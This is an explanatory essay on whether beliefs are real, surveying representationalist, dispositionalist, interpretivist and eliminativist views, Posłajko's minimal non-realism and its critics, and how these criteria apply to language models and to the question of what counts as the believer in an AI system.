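# Are Beliefs Real? Criteria for Judging Belief Attributions to People and AI Systems

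## What a belief is supposed to be and why its reality is disputed

In philosophy and cognitive science, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. It need not be religious or deeply held, and a person can have it without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A belief's content is how the world would have to be for the belief to be true. A belief attribution is a statement that someone or something believes a given thing. People often make such statements about colleagues, dogs and governments, and lately about AI systems. Folk psychology is the philosophers' term for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions.

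Although it seems obvious that people believe things, whether belief attributions pick out anything real has been disputed for decades. The dispute arises from how much a belief has to do in everyday explanations. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it.

In that explanation, Sydney's belief helps to cause her walk, and it is also true or false of the world. Had she thought the fridge was empty, she would presumably have stayed where she was. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is as the believer takes it to be. If a flatmate drank the last bottle an hour ago, Sydney's belief is false, but she still walks to the fridge. So the cause of her walk must be something about Sydney, while the truth of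 her belief depends on what is in the fridge. A belief has to both help cause behaviour and be true or false, unlike a headache, which causes behaviour but isn't true of anything, or a sentence in an unread book, which can be true but causes no one to act.

### Three accounts of believing

Representationalists hold that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to have an inner state that represents there being beer in the fridge and helps cause behaviour. By the Stanford Encyclopedia's estimate, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended an especially bold version, on which beliefs are sentences in a "language of thought", an inner code that the brain stores and manipulates much as a computer manipulates machine code. He argued that anyone able to think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we would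 expect if thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that can be rearranged. On this view, a stored sentence counts as a belief only if it is available for drawing conclusions and making plans. Other representationalists prefer inner maps to sentences, and still others think that networks of simple connected units, in brains or computers, represent things in a way that resembles neither.

In 1985 Fodor also gave a demanding definition of realism about beliefs and desires. A realist, he wrote, holds that there are mental states which cause behaviour, at least roughly in the way common-sense psychology describes, and that these same states can be true or false of the world (or, for desires, satisfied or not). The definition would not be met if one brain state sent Sydney to the fridge and calling her right or wrong about the beer were just a convenient way of summing her up. Fodor also meant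 the inner sentences literally. As Klempner (1997) describes the view in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, an observer with the right brain scanner and enough psychology could point to a spot and truthfully call it the person's belief that snow is white. Klempner himself thinks there are no such sentences to find. Fodor wrote that it would be "the end of the world" if his wanting something was not literally causally responsible for his reaching for it.

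Dispositionalists care much less about what is in the head. For them, to believe something is just to be disposed to act, reason and feel in the ways typical of that belief. If Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, that means Sydney would go to the fridge when thirsty, tell a guest where the beer is, see no need to go shopping, and be surprised by an empty shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what goes on inside him.

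Early dispositionalists tried to define belief by outward behaviour alone, which did not work. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas help, so nobody can list the behaviours that go with a belief without mentioning other beliefs and desires. People can also hide their beliefs, as a Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to do. Later dispositionalists, including the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, therefore allow the description to mention other mental states and count private reactions too, such as silent inner speech and felt surprise. This works well for people but makes machines harder to judge, because nobody knows whether a machine feels surprise. Schwitzgebel uses a separate term, belief*, for the behavioural side of belief, leaving open whether the believer is conscious.

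Interpretivists hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language and must work out what the speaker means and believes from behaviour alone. For him, a believer is a being that could in principle be interpreted this way. Daniel Dennett's version matters most for machines. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its design is for, as when we predict what an alarm clock will do without opening it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and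 predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The intentional stance can yield detailed predictions from little information. In Dennett's example, a Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and an eavesdropper hears her ask her husband whether he is coming home within the hour, whether he is bringing the boss, and if he could pick up some wine. The eavesdropper can now predict that a car will pull into the driveway and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A physicist working from particles would have to calculate every turn and near-collision on the road to make the same prediction.

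Dennett does not count everything that can be described this way as a believer. One could describe a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, but he argues that this gains nothing, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do. A thermostat is a marginal case. Dennett also denies that belief depends on the observer, an impression he had helped to create, since his earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) defined an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he held that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Martians who could calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors would still miss something if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

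Dennett can seem to hold conflicting views about whether a believer's inner make-up matters. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything that the stance predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Yet *True Believers* argues that the innards matter a great deal in practice. A simple thermostat's inner state is "about" the room's temperature only because of how the device is wired up. If the same device were connected to a water tank, the state would be about the water level. Suppose the device also had eyes and ears, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other settings in which it would still work, until for practical purposes only one interpretation fits. Rich behaviour therefore requires rich internal organisation. This still falls short of Fodor's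 realism, because the requirement applies to the system as a whole and no single part has to be the belief about heat. Dennett likens beliefs to centres of gravity, which objects really have but which can't be found by opening them up. When two interpretations predict equally well, he accepts that there is no fact about which is correct.

To judge whether a new candidate such as Rudolfo has beliefs, a representationalist would look inside him for a state that represents field goals as being worth three points and that he uses when he reasons about football. A dispositionalist would watch him for longer and in more unusual circumstances, and would probably also want to know what he privately concludes and feels. An interpretivist would try to predict his behavior by attributing beliefs to him, and would count him as a believer if that worked and no simpler method worked as well. All three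 may call Rudolfo a believer, but they would disagree if he turned out to have nothing inside that represents anything.

### Churchland's case against beliefs, and the replies

Eliminativists deny that beliefs exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* defines their view as the claim that people's everyday picture of the mind is badly mistaken, and that at least some of the mental states in that picture do not exist. Churchland (1981) gives the classic statement in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He argues that this everyday picture, known as folk psychology, is a theory with laws like any other, and so can be false. One law is that anyone who fears that something is so wants it not to be so. Another is that anyone who wants a result, and believes that some act within their power would bring it about, will do the act unless other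 wants interfere. Such laws relate propositions much as the laws of physics relate numbers.

Churchland had three complaints about this theory. First, it explains too little. It doesn't help explain sleep, mental illness, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run, and it can't explain how infants learn before they have language. Second, it doesn't improve. People explain one another about as well as Sophocles did, and they apply the theory to fewer things than when they thought the sea could be furious and the moon jealous. Third, and worst in his view, it is isolated from the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are merging into one account of human beings, and beliefs have no visible place in it.

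These complaints are not equally strong. Hardly anyone expected beliefs to explain sleep, and a theory can be right about some things without explaining others. Folk psychology's isolation from other sciences is harder to dismiss, because there is no agreed account of how a brain state comes to be about beer. Churchland's conclusion was more careful than his reputation suggests. He held that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, and that the facts so far supported nothing stronger.

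Churchland also anticipated the defence that beliefs are abstract patterns of organisation, which a science of neurons could never displace. He replied that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way, by defining "ensouled by mercury" as a disposition to shine, to melt under heat and to combine with certain other substances. Various metals would then be ensouled by mercury, and chemistry could never displace alchemy. The parody is a little unfair, since belief attributions predict far more than alchemy did, but it shows that a description can fit its object without marking any important division in nature. Churchland applied the same lesson to artificial intelligence, suggesting that arranging superficial signs might be the wrong way to make intelligence, as it was the wrong way to make gold.

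The most popular objection to eliminativism is that it refutes itself. Lynne Rudder Baker made this objection famous in 1987 as the charge of "cognitive suicide". On this argument, a statement is meaningless noise unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, there are no beliefs or intentions, so the statement of eliminativism is itself meaningless and cannot be true.

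Churchland replied that the argument assumes a theory of meaning built on beliefs, which is exactly what he was questioning. He borrowed a parallel from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, in which a seventeenth-century critic denies that living things contain a "vital spirit". The critic's opponents answer that if he were right he would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would be mere noise. Churchland's reply shows that the charge begs the question, but he still has to explain what someone who asserts eliminativism is doing, if not expressing a belief. William Lycan, who opposes eliminativism, lists the charge among the standard objections but states that his own case relies on none of them. Eliminativism still has defenders, such as Tümkaya (2022), in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism*.

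Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave a simpler and more effective reply in the early 1990s. They argued that the ordinary concept of belief comes from a set of platitudes about what believers do, and that people evidently fit them. Sydney says there is beer in the fridge, goes there when she wants one, and is annoyed to find none. That is what everyone means by believing there is beer in the fridge. No discovery about neurons could show that she believed nothing, any more than atomic physics could show that there are no tables. Most philosophers have found this persuasive, or at least have found the claim that nobody believes anything too incredible to accept.

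But the reply succeeds because it depends on very few assumptions about beliefs. If "Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge" required an inner sentence with that content causing her behaviour, it would be a bold guess about her brain rather than a platitude. It is certain because it can be true whatever is happening in her brain. The charge of self-refutation has the same limit. Even if it succeeds, and anyone who asserts anything must have beliefs, this doesn't settle what beliefs are, so dispositionalists and interpretivists could accept it without changing their views. Both replies count against "there are no beliefs", but neither gives any reason to think that beliefs are inner causes with content, as Fodor's realist holds. Some philosophers, the fictionalists, conclude that belief attribution is best understood as a kind of useful storytelling. Krzysztof Posłajko instead grants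 that beliefs exist and asks how real they are, judging by whether believers are objectively alike, whether beliefs causally explain behaviour, and whether their content has a basis in physical fact.

### What a language model is

The AI systems to which people now attribute beliefs are mostly language models, which are programs that continue text. A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the lengthened text. A chatbot generates its answer by repeating these steps.

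A neural network computes the probabilities from the text, using layers of simple arithmetic units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. The training program gives the network a passage and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can complete "The capital of France is", although no engineer programmed in the answer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller amount of chosen material, such as sample conversations or answers that people have rated. It gives the model its persona, the character it presents in its answers, which is usually a helpful assistant. Developers can also use fine-tuning to make a model assert a particular claim, true or false.

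The context is the text the model is working from at a given moment: its instructions, the user's messages, any documents it has opened, and its own output so far. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed and only the context changes. Suppose Sydney asks an assistant for a shopping list and mentions that her fridge is empty. The model learned in training that fridges keep beer cold, and this knowledge depends on the weights. The information that Sydney's fridge is empty appears only in the context, so another instance of the same model (a separate conversation with its own text) has no access to it.

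As the network processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers and passes it on. Researchers can record these numbers, which are the model's internal activity. To find out what information the activity carries, they train a probe, a simple classifier that uses only the activity as input. They might run a few thousand statements through the model, half of them true, fit the probe to sort the true from the false, and then test it on new statements. If it does well, the activity carries information that distinguishes the two groups. That does not show that the model uses the information. A thermometer on the wall carries information about the boiler but has no effect on it. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need an intervention, which here means altering the activity the probe reads and checking whether the model's answers change.

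So a representationalist has something to examine in a language model, and has better access to it than to anything in Rudolfo's head or Sydney's. Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out that the older literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on fairly dispositionalist assumptions. Language models may qualify on more theories than that, if their capacity to represent things is complex enough. Interpretivists can attribute beliefs to them even more easily. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay from 2024, argues that Dennett's stance is the best available tool for explaining these systems. Developers train a model to find its own way of doing a task instead of writing the solution themselves, so the design stance does little to help a user predict its answers. One reader of the essay pointed out that people say a thermostat "wants" the room warmer, just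 as they say a person does, but expect quite different things of each. Saying that a language model believes something is informative only to the extent that one knows which of the usual expectations about believers apply to it.

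## Separating whether beliefs exist from whether they are real

Anyone judging a belief attribution has to decide first whether to ask if Sydney has a belief about the beer or if that belief is real. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers treated these as one question. They followed the American logician W. V. Quine, who framed disputes about reality as disputes about what exists. A philosopher who doubted that beliefs were real therefore had to say that there were none, as Churchland did, and hardly anyone could accept that.

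Posłajko thinks it is easy to show that beliefs exist and much harder to show that they are real. His view, which he calls minimal non-realism, is that beliefs exist and people often attribute them truly, but beliefs are not natural enough to count as real. He defended it in his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), and in 2026 the journal *Studia Semiotyczne* published ten critical papers on the book with his reply.

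### The easy argument that beliefs exist

The argument that beliefs exist comes from deflationists, who hold that ordinary methods can answer most questions of the form "are there any Xs?". Stephen Schiffer illustrates this with numbers. Mars has two moons, so the number of Mars's moons is two, so there is at least one number, namely two. The conclusion follows from a fact of astronomy by rewording, without a separate search for numbers.

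In *Ontology Made Easy* (2015), Amie Thomasson recommends deciding whether a kind of thing exists by working out what must be true for the word to apply, then checking whether it is true. If a table is roughly a flat surface that holds things up, we can confirm that tables exist by looking around most kitchens.

Posłajko applies the same procedure to a man called Smith, who talks at length about the superiority of Linux, uses nothing else on his computers and nags everybody to switch. By the ordinary standards for using the word "believe", Smith believes that Linux is the best operating system. So at least one belief exists. Like Jackson and Pettit's appeal to platitudes, this argument requires no assumptions about what goes on inside the believer's head.

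Things that exist in this easy sense need not be human inventions. Thomasson's procedure also shows that there are boulders, which would have existed even if people never had. Posłajko insists that beliefs aren't human inventions either. He denies that Smith's belief comes into being when somebody attributes it to him, and he criticises interpretivists for coming too close to that view.

Some deflationists think this settles the matter and that any further argument about realism is confused. Posłajko disagrees, because an argument that establishes the existence of numbers, tables and beliefs equally easily can't show which of them matter to how the world works. Philosophers have drawn the same distinction on other topics. Early deflationists about truth said that there is no such property as being true, which proved very hard to maintain, and some of their successors say instead that the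 property exists but is not a natural one. Many readers take the linguist Noam Chomsky to deny that London exists, but the philosopher Daniel Stoljar reads him more charitably, as saying that being London is not the kind of property a science would use. On this reading, Chomsky thinks the same of desks and beliefs.

### Natural and arbitrary properties

Posłajko uses "not natural" in an exact sense taken from the American philosopher David Lewis. In 1983 Lewis proposed treating a property as a set of possible things. The property of being a donkey, for example, is the set of all actual and possible donkeys. Any set counts as a property, however unrelated its members, so there is a property that belongs only to Sydney's fridge, the planet Mars and every donkey born on a Tuesday. Nobody has a word for this property, and nobody would learn anything useful by finding out that something had it.

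Lewis called a small minority of properties natural. Things that share a natural property are objectively similar, and a thing's natural properties determine what it can cause. Two electrons have the same charge whether or not anyone compares them, and that charge makes them affect other charges in the same way. Probably only the properties in a finished fundamental physics would be perfectly natural. But naturalness comes in degrees, and Lewis counted a property as reasonably natural if a chain of definitions connects it to perfectly natural ones. The categories of sciences such as biology and economics presumably have this intermediate degree of naturalness.

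Using naturalness to sort the real from the unreal is an adaptation of Lewis's idea. Lewis did not intend it as a test of reality, and for him the Tuesday donkeys were as real as electric charge. Posłajko admits that nobody on either side of the old debate had put the question this way. On his definition, realists and non-realists disagree about whether believing something is a *reasonably* natural property. The question is not about perfect naturalness, because no one expects beliefs to appear in fundamental physics.

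### From naturalness to three criteria

Lewis's account of what natural properties do gives Posłajko his three criteria.

Natural properties make the things that have them objectively similar, so if beliefs are real, those who share a belief should be similar in this way too. Posłajko applies this test to particular beliefs and to the whole category. The first question is whether two people who believe that Paris is the biggest city in the European Union are objectively similar because they share that belief. The second is whether beliefs as a group differ from imaginings and delusions in some way that doesn't depend on how we choose to sort them.

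Natural properties also determine what things cause, so a real belief should figure in causal explanations of behaviour. Posłajko requires that these explanations can't do without beliefs. This is less strict than requiring beliefs to be causes at the most fundamental level, which would rule out everything above physics. But it demands more than a mention in some science's explanations, a test beliefs easily pass because historians often explain what people did by what they believed. It is not obvious whether beliefs meet Posłajko's requirement.

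Finally, a reasonably natural property has to connect with more fundamental ones. Lewis wanted definitions, but nobody can define money in terms of particles, so Posłajko settles for an intelligible explanation of the connection. For money, the explanation might appeal to people's economic preferences. For belief, he sees no great difficulty in explaining how an inner state could drive behaviour, but explaining how the state comes to have content is harder. Some philosophers would ground content in consciousness instead of physical facts. Posłajko leaves that project aside for simplicity, but grants that it could support realism if it succeeded.

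The two extreme positions give opposite answers on all three.

| Criterion | Realist | Minimal non-realist |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between believers | Belief is a kind with objective boundaries, and people who share a belief are objectively alike | The category is largely arbitrary, and sharing a belief marks no objective likeness |
| Causal explanation | Beliefs do genuine work in causal explanations of behaviour | Causal explanations of behaviour can do without beliefs |
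| Physical grounding of content | Natural facts can explain what beliefs are about | Nobody has an interesting explanation of this kind to offer |

Hardly anyone holds either position in its pure form. Someone might think content has a physical basis and still doubt that beliefs cause anything, and each criterion is a matter of degree. Representationalists come closest to the realist position. Posłajko places Chomsky, Davidson and Schwitzgebel nearer the opposing position, though he concedes Schwitzgebel would probably reject the label.

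Posłajko illustrates the non-realist's view with two people who believe that John F. Kennedy went to Harvard. One is a scholar of American politics who has visited the university and will talk about Kennedy for hours. The other is a bored student who half read a page of a textbook and remembers Kennedy as some politician from the old days and Harvard as some fancy school. They differ in what they remember, what they are disposed to say and do, and probably what comes to mind when they hear the sentence "Kennedy went to Harvard." The non-realist accepts that something about each of them makes the belief attribution true, but denies that it is the same sort of thing in both.

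Baker's charge that eliminativism refutes itself does not apply to this view. A minimal non-realist can sincerely say "I believe that beliefs are not natural properties," because on this view people do have beliefs, including that one. The view conflicts with common sense only about what beliefs are like.

### Money, heads of state, valves and predators

Reality in this sense comes in degrees, and Zawidzki complains in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence* that Posłajko's book never made clear where beliefs belong on the scale. They are obviously not like the Tuesday donkeys, or it would be a mystery why everyone relies on them. Zawidzki puts them level with money. Coins, banknotes and bank balances have no physical make-up in common, but economists can make surprising and reliable predictions about money. Zawidzki argues that money is also no easier to connect with physics than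 belief is, since what counts as ten pounds depends on what people believe and want.

In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, his reply to the critics, Posłajko answers that beliefs are less real than money, at least if economists do have such generalisations. He compares beliefs to heads of state. Heads of state exist and share a certain status, and diplomats have good reasons to keep track of who they are. But some are ceremonial figures and others are near-dictators, so you can infer little else from learning only that someone is a head of state. A belief attribution can therefore be true without being very informative.

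The category "head of state" is not projectible. A category is projectible if its members share properties beyond the ones that define it, so that findings about some members carry over to the rest. Horowitz had objected that beliefs are functional states, meaning that they are defined by what they do, and that Posłajko's definition rules out all functional states from the start. Posłajko replies by comparing two functional categories, valves and predators. He thinks the many types of valve have nothing substantial in common beyond what the definition contains, whereas predators apparently share a good deal besides hunting other animals. So "predator" can be a natural category even though it is functional, while "valve" can't.

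The example may be open to question, since taps and heart valves both tend to leak and Posłajko doesn't list what predators share. But the contrast shows what evidence would count. We call Smith a believer in Linux because of what he says, what he installs and how he nags. If people who meet that standard also share features we didn't use to pick them out, the belief resembles "predator"; otherwise, it resembles "valve". Posłajko concludes from the current evidence that beliefs resemble "valve", but accepts that new findings could overturn this.

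Posłajko argues that realists make substantial claims about how minds work, so they owe positive reasons for those claims, and non-realism is the default until they give some. That is a reasonable rule for choosing between theories, but it means that "not real" often amounts to "not shown to be real". Zawidzki thinks everyday life already provides the reasons. A detective who tricks a suspect into a self-incriminating decision has to keep track of what the suspect believes, and the trick often works. Posłajko would reply that people may predict one another well in some other way, and only afterwards describe what they did in terms of beliefs.

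### Objections to the definition of "real"

Six of the ten commentators complained that Posłajko's definition of realism is arbitrary. Bantegnie makes the sharpest version of this complaint in *Dispositionalism and Realism*. Posłajko's book classed dispositionalists as non-realists, on the grounds that dispositions are not working parts of the mind's machinery. Bantegnie asks why a belief should be any less real for being a disposition. He suggests that beliefs might count as real if psychologists found that the many dispositions involved in believing something, such as Smith's dispositions to praise Linux and to install it, occur together in a law-like way, or if neuroscientists found that the same underlying property produces them in every believer.

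Posłajko largely concedes the point. He admits to a failure of imagination and says he meant inner representations to be the clearest way for beliefs to be real, not the only way. He counts dispositions with a shared underlying basis as plainly real, provided they also give beliefs objective contents. In his view, dispositions that merely cluster together fall in the middle of the scale. He still objects that there is little evidence for the clustering. But he no longer excludes dispositionalism by definition, and psychologists could help to settle the remaining disagreement.

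Another critic, Bruno Mölder, an interpretivist at the University of Tartu, agrees with nearly everything in the book except its vocabulary. He has generally avoided the words "realism" and "anti-realism" in his own work because readers attach further commitments to them. He points out that a narrow definition leaves out things people associate with being real, and produces sentences that sound paradoxical, such as "beliefs exist but are not real". Posłajko defends his definition as a tool, designed to capture what philosophers care about when they argue over beliefs and to help them argue more productively. He accepts that other definitions are possible. If so, the word "real" carries little information by itself. "Smith's belief is not real" could mean that believers in Linux have little in common, that the belief explains nothing he does, or that nobody can say what makes it about Linux.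 Someone deciding how far to trust the attribution needs to know which of these is meant.

Hensel's *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach* makes a more radical criticism, arguing that naturalness is the wrong measure altogether. One of the two problems Hensel describes, the "problem of disappearing substance", is that realists can never lose. Suppose a realist says that beliefs are real and have some feature, and a critic shows that nothing in the head has it. Another realist can reply that only the theory of belief was mistaken and that beliefs themselves are still real, just as people who thought water was an element were still talking about water.

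Hensel gives examples of this from the literature. In 1991 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if the mind works like a certain kind of neural network, it contains no separate items like Fodor's inner sentences, and beliefs may not exist. John Heil answered that Fodor's theory was "not the only game in town". More recently Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum have given up the idea that a person's beliefs are largely consistent. On their account someone can store "Marty loves cheesecake" in one place and "Marty hates cheesecake" in another, and act sometimes on one and sometimes on the other. Hensel objects that each retreat leaves the claim "beliefs are real" with less content, though he doesn't say that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are wrong about the mind.

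Philosophers care about beliefs because beliefs are supposed both to have content and to cause behaviour, so Posłajko stipulates in advance that a realist may not give up either feature. If nothing has both, the non-realist is right, and there are "no semantic police" to stop anyone from calling something else a belief. This prevents the realist from retreating endlessly. But Hensel had anticipated this answer, and objects that states that have content and cause behaviour could exist even under theories of mind that contradict almost everything common sense says about belief. He would rather return to judging the whole body of psychological laws in which the word "belief" occurs, as Churchland did, but he admits that nobody has ever written down an agreed version of those laws.

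The "problem of disappearing reality" concerns whether passing Posłajko's test would show that a category is real. Strict theories of natural kinds require sharp boundaries and a single correct classification, which respectable scientific categories such as acids and biological species don't have. More lenient theories mainly require that a category support successful generalisations. But someone who thinks that all categories are human conventions can accept that some conventions do this, so meeting the requirement doesn't show that a category is real. Hensel's example is the choleric personality, a category from the theory of the four humours. That theory dominated medicine from roughly the second century to the seventeenth and, by the standards of the day, gave physicians many useful predictions. Hensel suggests that the choleric personality might even support generalisations better than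 argon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything.

Posłajko replies that we can only go by the evidence we have. There are many ways to make the word "belief" precise, and if even one of them keeps both content and causation and turns out to be projectible, the evidence favours realism. This doesn't fully answer Hensel's objection that a projectible category might still be a convention. The objection is less of a problem for non-realists, because failing even a lenient test counts against realism, and Hensel himself says that his argument in a way strengthens Posłajko's case. So a failure on the similarity criterion is stronger evidence against realism than a pass is for it. Even a failure needs some caution, since, as Hensel remarks, nobody counts the generalisations that rival categories support.

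### Dennett's rival yardstick

Dennett offered a different measure in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He held that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. Such a pattern is useful because it lets us predict with less effort, though with some mistakes.

Suppose someone logs whether Sydney went to her fridge or to the shop on each of 1,000 evenings when she wanted a beer. With one binary digit, or bit, per evening, the full log takes 1,000 bits. Another way to record the same information is to state that she believes there is beer in the fridge, which predicts "fridge" every time, and list the evenings when that prediction was wrong. Suppose the statement takes 100 bits. Each exception takes 10 bits, because ten bits have 1,024 combinations, enough to identify any one evening. With 20 exceptions, the new description takes 100 + 20 × 10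 = 300 bits, and the pattern is real. With 90 exceptions it takes 1,000 bits and saves nothing, although a more efficient way of coding the exceptions would allow more of them before the saving disappeared.

"She always goes to the fridge" would have done just as well without mentioning belief. The belief attribution does better when there is more to predict. Suppose we also log what she tells guests who ask for beer and whether she buys some when she passes the shop, and each log has 1,000 entries and 20 exceptions. Three separate habits would take 3 × 300 = 900 bits, while one belief that covers all three takes 100 + 3 × 200 = 700. And if the flatmate tells Sydney that the fridge is empty, we can correct all three predictions by changing one attribution.

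This calculation doesn't require Sydney to resemble other people who believe the same thing, or anyone to explain how her belief comes to be about beer. A belief could therefore pass Dennett's test and fail all three of Posłajko's. Even "valve" might pass, since someone who knows that a part is a valve can predict what the fluid will do without describing the part. Passing is a good reason to keep making the attribution, but it doesn't explain why the predictions succeed, which is largely what Posłajko's criteria are about.

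Zawidzki thinks that Dennett has an answer to this as well, and that Posłajko underrates his realism. Zawidzki quotes a passage from "Real Patterns" in which Dennett explains the order in behaviour by natural selection, which favours creatures that follow wise rules. The creatures need not have the rules written inside them, any more than a bird's wing contains the principles of aerodynamics. In a chess program, the order comes from the programmers' work instead. This would give the pattern a cause without requiring an inner sentence. But Zawidzki also mentions two standard difficulties: natural selection doesn't always find the best design, and ordinary people don't seem to attribute beliefs by asking what would be rational.

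### Whether ordinary people are mistaken about beliefs

Posłajko's book also claimed that ordinary people are wrong about what beliefs are. He argued that they attribute beliefs on superficial evidence, such as what a person says and does, but then infer that something inside the person causes the behaviour. If beliefs are not real in his sense, that inference is a mistake built into the everyday concept, and the concept needs revising. He meant this to apply only to educated people in the modern West.

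Much of Posłajko's evidence comes from how people use the word "because", an argument he borrows from Frances Egan (1995). People say "she quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" just as they say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. The remark about the fire is plainly causal, and there seems to be no reason to read the remark about smoking differently. Bantegnie replies that "because" has other uses. The temperature in a room drops because its molecules have less kinetic energy, and seven is a prime number because only one and itself divide it, yet neither remark describes one thing causing another. Posłajko answers that these explanations are broadly *a priori*, a matter of how concepts relate, whereas the link between a person's reasons and actions is contingent. This is a fair answer about the prime number, but it is less convincing about the temperature,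 since physicists had to discover that heat is molecular motion.

In *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, Kalis accepts that people use causal words when they talk about beliefs, but doubts that they have a definite notion of causation in mind. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, so it would be surprising if everyone else had agreed on a theory of it. Kalis also cites the ethnographer Matthew Carey, who reports that people in some communities of the Moroccan High Atlas generally explain someone's conduct by other conduct or by appearance ("he is unshaven"), not by what the person believes or intends. Comparative linguists found words for knowing and wanting in every language they studied, but some of those languages had no word for believing. Kalis suspects that Westerners who think of beliefs as inner causes picked up the idea from philosophers and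 psychologists.

Posłajko uses part of this to support his own view. If people can get along without postulating inner beliefs, then the success of everyday prediction doesn't prove that such beliefs are there. He also speculates that Western philosophy of mind grew out of a local habit of thinking in terms of hidden inner states, rather than the habit growing out of the philosophy, though he concedes that this would be hard to verify.

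Komorowska-Mach gives a third explanation in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, where she blames grammar. She distinguishes the skill of reading other people, which infants have in some form before they can speak, from talk about beliefs and from the theories that philosophers build on that talk. The skill takes in a person's whole situation at once, but to tell others what we have noticed, we have to divide it into nouns and clauses, such as "her belief that the road was closed". She compares this with saying that branches break because it is windy. We mean it causally, but nobody supposes that a thing called windiness breaks them. She thinks people talk in the same way about the beliefs of moths and of large language models, assuming that something inside guides the behaviour but leaving open what it is.

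Posłajko accepts most of this as a better description than his own, but he still holds that people do seem to think of beliefs as stored somewhere in the mind until the right circumstances activate them. The evidence doesn't settle who is right. Some of it is ordinary sentences that both sides can interpret. The rest is anthropological reports about whether some communities talk of inner states at all, and these can't show what an English speaker means by "because".

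The reality of beliefs doesn't depend much on the outcome. Horowitz, in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, distinguishes "belief non-realism", the view that beliefs exist but are not real, from "belief anti-realism", which adds that the everyday concept presents them as real, so that people are in error. The book had insisted on the addition, arguing that if people's concept of belief were as shallow as beliefs themselves, the concept would match the facts, and that this "looks very much like realism". Kalis, Bantegnie and Mölder all object that whether beliefs are natural properties has nothing to do with what anyone thinks about them.

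The addition also creates a problem for Posłajko's position. Bantegnie asks how everyday attributions can be true if the everyday concept requires an inner cause and there isn't one. Mölder raises the same problem by dividing the view into stages. Until people revise their concept, their attributions are false and Posłajko is a kind of eliminativist. Once they have revised it, the concept fits the facts and he is a realist by the book's own standard.

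Posłajko responds that the error is only partial. Smith provides plenty of superficial evidence that he believes in Linux, and that evidence makes it correct to say that he does. Only the further inference about what is going on inside him is false. Posłajko now agrees that one can be a non-realist without accusing anyone of a mistake, but says he wanted to preserve Churchland's thought that something is wrong with how we ordinarily picture our minds.

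The three criteria therefore test non-realism, while anti-realism needs separate evidence about what people infer from belief attributions. Someone who hears that an assistant "believes" a user's fridge is empty might conclude that the program has a stored inner state that will guide everything it does next. In that case, the concept has misled them in the way Posłajko describes. It has not misled them if they expect only that the assistant will put beer on the shopping list.

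## Choosing what the believer is: the model, the conversation or the character

We can ask whether Sydney's belief about the beer is real without first working out who holds it, because she has one body and one memory. With an AI assistant, the believer is harder to identify. Suppose an assistant adds beer to the shopping list because Sydney mentioned her empty fridge. If we say "It believes the fridge is empty," "it" could mean the trained network (which is serving many other people at the same time), this one conversation, the helpful character Sydney seems to be talking to, or the whole app with its saved notes. We have to settle this before applying the three criteria, because we can't ask whether two believers are alike until we know whether there are two.

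Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem and point out that even people who regard AI beliefs as a useful fiction have to face it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a list of six candidates: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the system with its surrounding tools. The table below gives the candidates that matter most for belief and what each would imply about Sydney's fridge if AI systems have beliefs at all.

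| Candidate | What it is | Does it believe that Sydney's fridge is empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, wherever they are in use | No, because her message doesn't change the weights |
| Hardware | The machines doing the calculations | Only while they handle her conversation, among many others |
| Instance | One model working on one conversation | Yes, until another model takes over |
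| Thread | One conversation, whichever models work on it | Yes, until the conversation ends |
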